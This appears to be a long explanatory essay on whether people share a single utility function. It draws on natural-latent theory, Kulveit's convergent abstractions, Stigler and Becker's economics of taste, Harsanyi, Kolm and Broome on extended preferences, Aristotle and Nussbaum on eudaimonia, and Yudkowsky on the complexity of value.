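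These results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. This matters because most interesting natural latents are approximate. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. The idea is also meant to cover everyday concepts. An earlier post, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

Upward translation requires cells, however, and not every natural latent provides them. A commenter under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example in which the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, the mirror gives no further information about your skin. If you've seen the mirror, your skin gives hardly any further information about the temperature. But you can't work out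 the exact temperature from the mirror and your skin, so their states don't sort into cells by temperature, and temperature is only a *stochastic* natural latent. A *deterministic* one would be coarser, such as whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, and would sort the states into cells. This works only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, David Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* announced a new proof for two observables, which he developed with help from language models and checked with the proof software Lean. The new proof shows that the deterministic latent's total error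 is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's. By late August, work in the comments had reduced this factor to 96.

A factor of 96 is still large. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost the uncertainty of a coin toss. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2, and a commenter reported a proof that it is at least 1.948.

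The theory gives some support to the claim that people share abstract variables. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already narrowed down its possible meanings. But two people with the same concept of temperature can still want a room at different temperatures. The theorems are about what Alice and Bob believe, so they don't establish the part of the convergence hypothesis that concerns what people want.

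### Convergent abstractions and the concept of "good"

Jan Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative, in which minds that learn in similar environments under similar pressures may acquire similar concepts. The hypothesis is based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but similar shapes, because they all needed to move quickly through water. For minds, one nearly universal pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, but for many purposes it is enough to treat the apple as one object with a position and a momentum. Kulveit therefore expects many kinds of minds to treat things as objects.

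Convergence can also depend on accidents of history. Squid hunt in the same seas as sharks but have a very different shape, because they have no backbone. If shared concepts also depend on history, finding a concept in similar minds doesn't show that all minds would have it.

Kulveit's main evidence comes from image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. A standard classifier recognizes apples in ordinary photographs about as people do. But someone trying to fool it can add what looks to people like faint noise and make it confidently label the apple a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple therefore differs from the human one, even though the two agree on ordinary photographs.

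Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the labels to be consistent across them. This made the classifiers much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, an attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Kulveit concludes that concepts like ours emerge from photographs on the internet, but only in systems constrained to treat different scales alike.

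If "good" is a natural abstraction in the strong sense, a capable enough learner studying human data should arrive at something close to it. If it is only a convergent abstraction, people and AI systems may agree in a great many cases but still have different concepts, and strong optimization could exploit the differences. Kulveit doesn't know which is true. He mentions that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model, has led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general and possibly natural concept of good.

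Commenters under the essay were also divided. One guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction, but thought it could be one for a mind trying to predict human behaviour. Another traced moral instincts to our evolution as social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If that is right, people in different cultures would share the concept, but intelligent aliens with the social life of ants might not.

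The convergence hypothesis is about humans, so it may need only the weaker view. People have similar brains, bodies and childhoods, so there is good reason to expect their concepts to be similar. But people can share a concept of good without sharing preferences. As a third commenter put it, concepts determine how people categorize the world, while instincts determine what motivates them. For instance, people understand both egoism and altruism without being completely egoistic or altruistic.

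### The same six states in different cells

Even if everyone accepts the same cells, whether they agree can depend on which cells those are. A and B agreed perfectly when one cell contained *a*, *b* and *c* (worth 10, 9 and 8 to A, and 8, 9 and 10 to B) and the other contained *d*, *e* and *f* (worth 0 to both). We can instead divide the same six states into three cells of two, again with equal probabilities within each cell.

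| Cell | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *d*} | 5 | 4 |
| {*b*, *e*} | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| {*c*, *f*} | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between A and B was 0.97 at the concrete level and is now −1. Each new cell contains one state that both people like and one that both dislike, so averaging hides their large agreement and leaves only their small disagreement about *a*, *b* and *c*.

For instance, let *a*, *b* and *c* be a country at peace under a red, white or blue flag, and let *d*, *e* and *f* be the same country at war under those flags. A and B are allies if we group the states by whether there is a war, but opponents if we group them by flag. Neither grouping is arbitrary, because an observer in almost any town could find out whether the country is at war and which flag it flies. The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore be true and still not determine which of these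 variables to keep at the next level.

Most groupings preserve the agreement in this example. There are ten ways to divide six states into two cells of three, and fifteen ways to divide them into three cells of two. A and B rank the cells identically in 19 of these 25 groupings. They rank the cells in opposite orders in the other six, which pair each of *a*, *b* and *c* with one of *d*, *e* and *f*.

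A and B would both have good reason to reject the grouping by flag, because peace and war differ by at least 8 points for each of them, while the three flag cells differ by at most 1. But this reason comes from their values. A nationalist who gives 10 to both states with a red flag and 0 to all the others would keep the flag variable and ignore the war variable. So the commenter who thought that people with different values might make different abstractions is right about this choice, even if Ruthenis is right that both variables exist independently of anyone's values.

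### Wanting the same thing for oneself

An agent-relative preference refers to the person who has it, such as "that I eat food that tastes good to me". Everyone may have this preference, but "I" and "me" refer to a different person each time. A pizza lover and a seafood lover each want their own food to taste good, and one could get this without the other.

Immanuel Kant discussed this problem in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), arguing against people who thought the desire for happiness could provide a universal practical law because everybody has it. He compared the harmony this would produce to a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted the same thing as his brother, the Emperor Charles V, when both wanted Milan.

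The two kings' preferences have the same form, "that I rule Milan", but different objects. Francis wants Francis to rule Milan, and Charles wants Charles to rule it. The strong version of the convergence hypothesis requires the same object, because it is about utility functions over states of the world. "I rule Milan" is true or false of a state of the world only once we say who "I" is, and filling in the two names gives two opposed utility functions.

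Describing the kings' goals more abstractly doesn't solve this. "I rule a rich city" still refers to a particular king. The kings can agree on "Somebody rules Milan", but only because it leaves out which of them rules it, which is what they are fighting about.

How much agent-relative preferences conflict depends on people's circumstances. If two people care only about their own welfare, the correlation between their utility functions is the correlation between their levels of welfare. It is close to 1 if they are in the same lifeboat, and −1 if they are kings competing to rule Milan.

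Concern for others also brings preferences closer together. Suppose the welfare of each of *N* people varies independently and by the same amount. Each person gives a weight of 1 to their own welfare and a weight of *k* to the welfare of every other person. The correlation between any two people's utility functions is then

(2*k* + (*N* − 2)*k*²) / (1 + (*N* − 1)*k*²).

With only two people, a weight of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.8, and a weight of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.02. But in a population of a million, a weight of 0.01 gives a correlation of 0.99, because everyone else's combined welfare matters far more to each person than their own. The correlation falls to about 0.5 if the weight is 0.001, and to about 0.01 if it is 0.0001. For 8.1 billion people, a weight of one part in 90,000 is enough for a correlation of 0.5.

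This is a better argument for convergence than the counting argument, because a little concern for each stranger could make people agree closely about outcomes that affect the whole world. But it only works if concern adds up across strangers, so that a disaster with a million victims matters a million times as much as a disaster with one. Many people's concern seems to grow much more slowly. If people care about the average welfare of others instead of the total, the weight on each stranger shrinks as the population grows, and the correlation is close to 0 for large populations. People who agree about the fate of the world can still fight over Milan if who wins makes little difference to everyone else's welfare.

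### Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Two people can also agree about an abstract state because they expect different things to happen in it. Suppose two people are voting on whether to hold a convention to write a new constitution. The secular voter gives a secular constitution a utility of 10 and a religious one 0, and the religious voter has the opposite utilities. Both give 6 to keeping the old constitution, and each is 80% sure that their own side would win at the convention. The convention then has an expected utility of 8 for each voter, so both vote for it.

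People sometimes support the same option only because their different beliefs offset their different tastes. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated it in 2004 with two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is confident of winning.

Upward translation has the same problem, because it uses each person's own probabilities. It gives both voters the same utility function, with 8 for the convention and 6 for the old constitution. They therefore count as converged under the formula for the strong version, although they want opposite constitutions.

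Suppose instead that both voters accept the same probability *p* that the secular side will win. The convention is then worth 10*p* to the secular voter and 10(1 − *p*) to the religious one. These numbers add up to 10, so they can't both be more than 6. At least one voter should therefore prefer the old constitution whatever *p* is, and both should if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

This can't happen to Alice and Bob if they have the same deterministic natural latent and make the same predictions about the concrete states, because they then agree on the cells and on the probability of each state within a cell. But people with different politics or religions often make different predictions, especially about the effects of large changes to society.

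A test of the convergence hypothesis should therefore translate everyone's utilities with the same probabilities, which someone has to choose. Mongin had shown that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group that maximizes expected utility can't in general respect all their unanimous preferences unless one member acts as a dictator. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that the group be required to respect unanimous preferences only when the choice depends on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They showed that, under some technical conditions, the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If the two voters have equal weight, their probabilities of 80% and 20% average to 50%. At that probability, the convention is worth 5 to each of them, and both should vote to keep the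 old constitution.

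## The economists' claim that everyone has the same underlying tastes

Economists had a version of the convergence hypothesis decades before Ruthenis's post. When two families have the same income and face the same prices, but one buys wine and the other buys beer, economists traditionally attribute the difference to taste and leave psychologists to explain it. Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should keep looking for an explanation. The title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which they reinterpreted to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are stable and much the same for everyone, so there is nothing to argue about. In their view, people behave differently because they face different prices and have different incomes.

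Stigler and Becker claim that people share the same tastes for abstract things, such as prestige or the appreciation of music, which they get from the goods they buy. The claim would be indefensible if it were about specific goods, such as pizza and seafood.

### Tastes for what goods produce

Kelvin Lancaster had taken a step in this direction in 1966, with a model in which people want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. A meal, for instance, has nutritional and aesthetic characteristics. In the model, everyone gets the same characteristics from the same good, but people choose differently because they value those characteristics differently.

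Stigler and Becker put the differences in the other place. Each household has a utility function over abstract goods, which they call commodities, and makes the commodities itself:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ).

Here Zᵢ is the amount of a commodity, Xᵢ the market goods that go into it, tᵢ the household's time, S its skills and other human capital, and Yᵢ everything else that affects production. The function U is the same for everyone, but the inputs available to each person differ.

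Households make commodities rather than buying or selling them, but each commodity has a shadow price, which is the value of the money and time the household needs to make one more unit. Two families that shop at the same store can face very different shadow prices, because one has more skill or gives up higher wages for each hour at home. Price differences can therefore explain much more behavior than they could if only store prices counted.

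Going from market goods to commodities resembles Ruthenis's move to a more abstract level, except that his cells are the same for everyone. In the economists' model, the same concert can give one listener a lot of appreciation and another very little.

### Music and heroin

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker think that the taste stays the same and the shadow price of music appreciation falls. In their model, appreciation depends on listening time and musical skill, and skill depends on education and on how much music the person has appreciated before.

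For example, suppose that appreciation M equals skill S times hours of listening t, and that everyone has ten free hours and the utility function 2√M + Z, where Z is the hours left for other things. Utility is then highest when a person listens for S hours. A novice with a skill of 1 listens for one hour and gets one unit of appreciation. A listener with a skill of 4 listens for four hours and gets 16 units. The two have the same utility function, but a unit of appreciation takes the novice an hour and the skilled listener 15 minutes. Someone who recorded only their hours would conclude that practice had changed the skilled listener's tastes.

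This example leaves out the future. In the full model, listening today also builds skill for later, and that benefit offsets part of what the listener gives up to listen. The young have more years to use the skill, so they should spend more time on music than their present enjoyment alone would justify.

Heroin works the other way, because using it reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria. Suppose euphoria H is this capacity S times the amount of heroin used, and everyone has the utility function Z − 4/H, where Z is now the money left after buying heroin at one unit of money per unit. A new user with a capacity of 4 takes one unit of heroin and gets 4 units of euphoria. When the capacity has fallen to 1, the same person takes two units and gets 2 units of euphoria, even though their tastes haven't changed.

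A 1% fall in the shadow price raises the amount people want by about 2% for musical appreciation, but by only about 0.5% for euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for it responds so little to price, not that demand responds so little because heroin is addictive. They also predict that taxes or the arrest of dealers would reduce addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, but would have a much larger effect on goods like music.

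People with the same tastes can still have conflicting interests. Stigler and Becker treat fashionable clothes as a means of producing social distinction, and note that one person's gain in distinction generally requires somebody else's loss. People who share a taste for distinction are therefore rivals for it. The shared function U depends on each household's own commodities, so it is agent-relative, like the two kings' wish to rule Milan.

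### What would make the claim false

Stigler and Becker offer their claim as a research strategy. They say that it cannot be proved directly, and that economists should choose between it and the traditional view by asking which gives more useful results. They admit that it is easy to find things the claim does not yet explain, such as inflation or the rarity of polygynous families in modern societies. They call the hypothesis "trivial" because it amounts to advice to apply standard economic reasoning as widely as possible, but they also think it is demanding, because economists who adopt it cannot explain a puzzle by saying that tastes differ.

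The economists can also explain why behaviour sometimes stays the same when prices and incomes change, which they say might contradict their claim. Gathering information and making decisions take time and effort, so it can be better to follow a habit than to work out the best response to a temporary change. Older people may keep their old ways even after a permanent change because they have fewer years in which to benefit from new skills. These explanations are plausible, but household production has so many possible inputs that no single observation could refute the general claim.

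Particular models are easier to refute. The prediction about taxes could be wrong, and so could a prediction about advertising. Stigler and Becker assume that advertising makes buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of some commodity, such as prestige. A firm can then gain from advertising even if it has many perfect competitors in supplying that commodity, and its gain may increase with competition. On the conventional view, firms in perfectly competitive markets gain nothing from advertising. Stigler and Becker cite such implications as evidence that they have done more than change the language.

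To refute the claim that tastes are alike, someone would have to decide in advance which inputs count, measure them, and find people who have the same inputs but persistently choose differently. Stigler and Becker report no such test. Their four main cases (addiction, habit, advertising and fashion) are mostly about whether tastes change. They say they have not considered systematic differences in taste between groups, though they claim that nobody has explained any significant behaviour by assuming such differences. They would also welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their evidence therefore supports stable tastes much better than shared ones, which the convergence hypothesis requires.

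### Making the causes of tastes part of what people prefer

Welfare economists arrived at shared preferences because they wanted to compare how well off different people are. Many of them thought that all knowledge of well-being had to come from preferences, but one person's preferences don't show how that person's well-being compares with anyone else's. Harsanyi's solution, proposed in 1955 and developed in 1977, was to assume that everyone ranks complete lives the same way, where a life includes the personality of whoever lives it. This shared ranking would show who is better off. If it also covered lotteries over lives, it would put everyone's utilities on a single scale, so we could add them up without choosing a unit for each person. Multiplying them would still require choosing a zero point for the scale.

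Preferences of this kind are called extended preferences. Formally, they rank pairs, each made up of a possible world and a person in it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena can also compare eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. One might object that this comparison makes no sense, because Makena could not have been Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply that people can have beliefs of this kind about themselves, so they can have preferences of this kind too. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a madman called Heimson believes that he himself is David Hume, though he may know that Heimson is not Hume.

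The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had a procedure for making everyone's extended preferences the same. He describes it in *Justice and Equity* (Kolm 1997), a translation of a book he published in 1971. He starts from the idea that if two people's preferences differ, something must cause the difference. He moves that cause, such as their education, into the description of what they are choosing between, and continues until no differences remain. He calls the result a fundamental preference.

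Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs Harsanyi's argument for the same conclusion. It has these steps.

1. Everyone's preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing.
2. The same psychological laws apply to everyone, so two people with exactly the same causes would have the same preferences.
3. A single function U(x, χ; φ) therefore describes everyone's preferences, where x stands for conditions of life, χ for personal characteristics, and φ for all the causes of the person's preferences.
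4. People can also have preferences about these causes, so we can include all of them in x and χ.
5. U therefore represents one ranking of complete lives, which everyone shares.

### Broome's objection

Broome accepts that U is the same for everyone but denies that it represents a shared ranking. The variables before the semicolon are the objects of preference, and those after it are its causes. In his example, your preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on your age *t*:

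U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

The function describes what you want at each age, not whether you want to be that age. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.79 at age 25 and 3.99 at age 75 (using natural logarithms), but this doesn't mean that you would rather be 75. We can multiply U by 100/*t*, where *t* is your age, without changing your preferences between comfort and excitement at any age, and the result then falls from 15.16 at 25 to 5.32 at 75.

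The same is true of musical skill in the example above. The novice reaches a utility of 11 and the skilled listener reaches 14, but dividing the function by √S changes these numbers to 11 and 7 without changing either person's choice of hours. The original numbers therefore don't show that everyone would prefer to be skilled. Stigler and Becker can reply that some people practise in order to become skilled, which does show that those people want the skill, but not that people who never start practising want it.

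Step 5 therefore fails, because U contains a separate ranking of lives for each possible set of causes, and different causes have shaped different people. Similarly, the law that children learn the language they hear spoken around them applies to every child and explains why children speak different languages.

Step 4 includes the causes among the objects of preference, but this doesn't help. The causes then appear twice, once as those a person imagines having and once as those the person has really had. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He cares about this now, though he knows he wouldn't if he were a financial adviser. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Kolm's procedure seems to assume that people escape the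 influence of the causes of their values by thinking about them, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

Greaves and Lederman agree, and use an example from Broome in which Olga values learning more than money and Neil values money more than learning. Even if the description of each career includes all the causes of these values, Olga still prefers the academic's life and Neil the banker's. They think this could still be true if both were fully informed and rational in the usual sense.

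They also show that trouble can arise even where extended preferences agree. Suppose that Neil has more talent for scholarship and Olga has more talent for banking, but each chooses the career they value. Both think that it would be better to be a scholar as Neil than as Olga, and better to be a banker as Olga than as Neil. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life, and also respect every preference they share, we get these judgements:

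- Olga is better off as a scholar than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both prefer it.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as a scholar, because he prefers it.
- Neil as a scholar is better off than Olga as a scholar, because both prefer it.

The judgements form a circle, so no ranking can satisfy all of them. One could avoid this by requiring everyone to accept Olga's ranking of Olga's possible lives and Neil's ranking of Neil's, but Greaves and Lederman argue that ordinary standards of rationality don't require this.

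### Two defences of a shared ranking

Kolm replied to the objection in his foreword to the English translation. He accepts that an argument about the causes of preferences cannot establish a shared ranking, and says that Harsanyi, Stigler and Becker overlooked this. But he thinks an argument about the causes of happiness or satisfaction can establish one. Happiness is a state that people are in, so one person can really be happier than another, and we can't rescale the numbers separately for each kind of person. He thinks we can sometimes make such comparisons with confidence, for instance between a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 and a surfer in Malibu.

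This reply gives Kolm a way to compare people, but it doesn't show that they want the same thing. From universal laws of happiness, we could predict how happy each life would make each kind of person. People would rank lives by how happy they would be in them only if they cared about nothing else. Kolm says the link between preference and happiness is either a psychological hypothesis or a matter of definition. If it is a hypothesis, anyone who would give up some happiness to contribute to knowledge is a counterexample. If it is a definition, adopting it won't change how much people disagree about knowledge and money.

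Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's work, one that does not depend on causes. If you had all of Olga's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would be left. Her life would therefore be exactly as good for you as it is for Olga, and the same is true for everyone else. So if one complete life is better than another for anybody, it is better for everybody. If people also prefer what is better for them, they must all rank complete lives the same way.

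Broome accepts everything except the last step. People make mistakes, so the argument applies at most to rational and well-informed preferences. Even then, he doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better, because lives contain different kinds of goods, such as learning and luxury, and there is no objective scale for weighing them against each other. People can weigh these goods differently without being irrational or ill-informed. He suspects that supporters of the argument assume that a good life consists of only one thing. If so, the argument can't show that everyone values a single variable, because it relies on a very similar assumption.

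### Explaining a disagreement or relabelling it

We can always write down one utility function for everyone if we don't restrict what counts as a circumstance. Let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility for x, and define U(x, i) = uᵢ(x). Everyone now has the function U, and people differ only in the "circumstance" of who they are. Any group of people would share U in this sense, including the nurse and the sadist, so sharing it doesn't show that their tastes are similar.

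Attributing different choices to circumstances rather than tastes explains those choices only if we can identify the circumstances without looking at the choices themselves. Suppose seafood tastes bitter to people with a certain taste receptor, and a laboratory can detect the receptor without asking what anyone eats. We can then predict who will avoid seafood, and a drug that blocks the receptor should change what they order. But if the only evidence that someone is "bad at producing tastiness from seafood" is that they order pizza, that description just restates their preference for pizza.

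Kolm points out that a fundamental preference contains more information about a society when fewer personal characteristics have been moved into the description of the alternatives. He therefore recommends moving the smallest set that makes everyone's preferences the same, and thinks that what remains, if the society is all of humanity, is human nature. It would be a remarkable discovery if a dozen measurable characteristics were enough for 8.1 billion people, but if we had to move everyone's complete biography, we would learn almost nothing about them from the shared preference.

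Explaining why two people's preferences differ may not remove their disagreement. To check, we can ask them to rank the same complete situations, including the circumstances that differ, by the values they have now. Two people who would buy the same house if they had the same money don't disagree about houses. Someone with the bitter receptor might be happy to take the drug and eat seafood. If so, their disagreement with the seafood lover was about how the food tastes to each of them. Olga's and Neil's upbringings may fully explain their values, and each might have had the other's values with the other's upbringing, but neither wants those values now, so they still disagree.

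Ruthenis's food example probably passes this test, since few people care which foods they enjoy as long as they enjoy their food. Religion is a harder case. We might say that a believer and an atheist both want a meaningful life, and their upbringings may predict quite well where each of them finds it. But many believers would not see a contented life without God as another way to get the same thing, and would refuse a drug that made them satisfied with it. For them, the word "meaning" covers things that they rank differently.

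## Eudaimonia as the shared goal

Eudaimonia, usually translated as "happiness", is the first of Ruthenis's candidates for the variable that everyone values. Like "meaning", it is a word people can share while ranking lives differently, as Aristotle pointed out in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*. He wrote that ordinary and refined people both call the highest good eudaimonia and equate it with living well and doing well. But most people think it is something obvious, such as pleasure, wealth or honour, and the wise disagree with them. The same person may even change his answer, naming health when ill and wealth when poor.

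Aristotle judges candidates for the highest good by two criteria. The highest good must be final, meaning that people want it for itself and never as a means to something else, and self-sufficient, meaning that a life with it lacks nothing. Wealth fails because it is only useful for getting other things. Honour depends too much on the people who give it, and virtue alone isn't enough, because a virtuous person could sleep through life or suffer terribly.

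Aristotle admits that calling happiness the highest good "seems a platitude", so he gives a fuller account. A flute player's good lies in playing well, and if human beings have a function, their good lies in performing it well. Because plants also grow and animals also perceive, he concludes that the human function is to live by reason. The human good is then activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. This account is specific enough that anyone who prefers a life of comfortable enjoyment disagrees with it, and Aristotle thought most people preferred such a life.

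### Formal and substantive accounts

A *formal* account of the good life describes eudaimonia only by its role, as whatever makes a life go well, while a *substantive* account specifies what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* gives the standard division of substantive theories into three kinds. According to hedonism, a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure and little pain. According to desire theories, it goes well if people get what they want. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better even for someone who doesn't want or enjoy them.

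These theories can rank the same lives differently. One woman is cheerful all her life because her friends hide that they despise her. Another wants only to count the blades of grass in the city's parks, and does so for fifty years with little enjoyment. A third discovers a vaccine and raises children who love her, but she is often miserable and never wins the prize she most wants. Hedonism ranks the first life highest, a desire theory the second, and most objective lists the third. Supporters of all three can still accept the formal account, because they all have views about what makes a life go well.

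The convergence hypothesis is about utility functions over states of the world, and a formal account of eudaimonia assigns no utility to any state until somebody specifies its content. If people each specify it for themselves, we get back the different functions we started with, and sharing the word "eudaimonia" produces no more agreement than sharing the word "good" did in the two-state example. If one person specifies it for everybody, the functions are identical, but many people will reject the result. The hypothesis therefore needs an account substantive enough to rank the three women's lives and acceptable to most people.

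Aristotle made a practical version of this point against Plato's followers, who believed in a single Form of the good. He found it hard to see how knowing the "good itself" would make a weaver or a carpenter better at his craft. Even a doctor, he added, studies the health of human beings, or perhaps of one particular patient, rather than health in the abstract.

The number of goods matters too. One criticism in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* is that the usual division of theories of well-being into three kinds conflates whether goods are objective with whether there are several of them. An objective list could have only one item, which would fit Ruthenis's single variable well, but a list of twenty items would not, even if everyone accepted it.

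To share one utility function, people would also have to want eudaimonia for the same people. Aristotle's self-sufficient life includes parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, but he sets a limit there because the list would otherwise be endless. Citizens of two rival cities could therefore accept his whole account and still want opposite outcomes.

### Rival answers to the same questions

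The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes the best case for an account between the two extremes in *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987). She argues that Aristotle starts from parts of life in which nearly every human being has to make choices, rather than from a list of qualities his society admired. Everyone has to respond somehow to danger, bodily appetites and insults, for example. Nussbaum calls these parts of life spheres, and uses them to answer the many people who see the virtues as local because Greek gentlemen and Christian monks admired such different qualities.

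The *thin* definition of a virtue is a reliable disposition to act well in its sphere, whatever that involves. A *thick* definition specifies what acting well there involves. Nussbaum compares this to the word "thunder". People hear a noise in the clouds and name it before they know what it is. Someone who attributes it to Zeus and someone who gives the scientific explanation have rival theories of the same thing, because both are referring to that noise. Nussbaum argues that societies with different ideals are likewise giving rival answers to the same question.

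| Sphere of life | Aristotle's answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, especially of death | An inward courage that serves the community | Waving swords around |
| Bodily appetites | Moderation | Plato's asceticism |
| Insults and slights | Limited, controlled anger | The quick anger that many Greeks thought manly |
| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Christian humility |

The thin definitions give people more guidance than "whatever makes a life go well" because they divide a good life into parts and specify what a person has to deal with in each. They are also hard to reject, since a hermit who says that generosity has no place in his life still does something with his property.

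Nussbaum considers the objection that a single question need not have a single answer. People hear thunder directly, so any theory of it has to fit what they hear. With the virtues, by contrast, people share only the circumstances that call for a response. Everyone faces death, but it doesn't follow that one response to it is right for everyone. Different societies may not even be looking for a common answer.

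Nussbaum thinks debate should eliminate some answers, such as an old law in the Greek city of Cyme that convicted a man of murder if his accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. She accepts that a small number of acceptable accounts may remain, and leaves open whether a more general account could cover them all. She also expects a general account to take different forms in different places. Friends in England and friends in ancient Athens have different customs for visiting, but in both places they can wish each other well, enjoy each other's company and share a conception of the good.

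This reply makes the convergence hypothesis plausible for friendship, where much of the disagreement is within-cell. In the table's last row, however, a Christian who thinks people should consider themselves small and an Aristotelian who thinks great people should know their greatness rank the possible attitudes in nearly opposite orders. Calling both attitudes "the proper view of one's own worth" doesn't make them two forms of the same thing. Nussbaum says that ruling out accounts based on original sin would be a major achievement. It might be, but it would require one side to lose the argument.

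The objection that she takes most seriously is that the spheres themselves vary between cultures. The historian Michel Foucault found that the Greeks treated sexual desire alongside hunger and thirst, as a drive to master, and didn't think that the sex of one's partner mattered much morally. Nussbaum concedes that modern debates about homosexuality are therefore not a continuation of a Greek one, and that nobody experiences death or desire without some cultural shaping. But she points to a great deal of overlap. Everyone has a body that needs food, begins life as a helpless infant and has to plan how to live, and people from different countries who sit down to discuss hunger usually find that they are discussing the same problem. (She is less sure about generosity, because one can imagine a human life without private property.)

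Nussbaum's argument gives good reason to think that people share many abstract variables. It does much less to show that they rank the values of those variables alike, and her version of Aristotle's list has eleven separate spheres. The argument is also mainly about which answers are right, although she does quote Aristotle's remark that people seek the good rather than the way of their ancestors, which is a claim about what they want. If that is true, people would change their answers when shown a better one, but they would converge only on reflection. The article *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tries out her framework by criticizing Aristotle's account of friendship and proposing a modern alternative. The two accounts still differ, although they can be compared, as Nussbaum hoped.

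### Whether one variable is enough

Aristotle doubted that all good things share one property that makes them good. Snow and white lead are white in the same sense, but he thought that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in ways that are "distinct and diverse". He still thought that people have a single final end, happiness (eudaimonia). He did not count it as one good among others, because adding even a small good to it would then make it better. On one reading, eudaimonia is the whole package of goods, in which case we can't tell from the name how to compare one package with another.

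The modern form of this doubt is the thesis that human value is complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, argues that no short description of a goal would lead an AI system to do acceptably good things if it had to act on the description alone, without learning more from people. He illustrates this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. They include:

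- life, consciousness, activity, health and strength
- pleasure, happiness and contentment
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom
- beauty, harmony and aesthetic experience
- moral virtue, love, friendship, cooperation and fair distribution
- power, achievement, self-expression and freedom
- peace and security, but also adventure and novelty
- a good reputation

The list would be shorter if people wanted some of these things only as a means to others, for example if they wanted freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky's test is to look for other ways of getting the supposed end. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so someone who cares only about happiness might promote freedom if nothing better were available. With enough power, though, they would produce happiness directly and stop promoting freedom. Anyone who would regret losing freedom in that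 case must value it for itself.

He divides the thesis into three claims. The first is that what people value consists of many independent facts. Suppose we try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. It first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. We have to add that the person's relationships should be real, and then explain what makes a relationship good, because none of our earlier answers settles the next question.

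The second claim is that no simple principle generates all these facts. Yudkowsky expects this in advance mainly because hardly any long strings of data have a short description. He says fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990. (The true figure is far lower, about 1 in 10²⁴.) Like most counting arguments, this one assumes random selection, but evolution and culture didn't pick human values at random from all possible strings. A string can also look random and still have a short description, as the digits of π do. The failure of past attempts to reduce value to one thing, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure, is better evidence for the claim.

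The third claim is that value is fragile, so a goal could match 95% of the right description and still produce none of the value. For instance, it might include everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

The thesis doesn't contradict the convergence hypothesis, because everybody could have the same complicated utility function. But it counts against Ruthenis's suggestion that a single variable might remain at the top, unless "eudaimonia" is a short name for something complicated. And if value is fragile, "approximately equal" utility functions guarantee little, because two people whose functions match in nearly every detail might each find the other's ideal world worthless.

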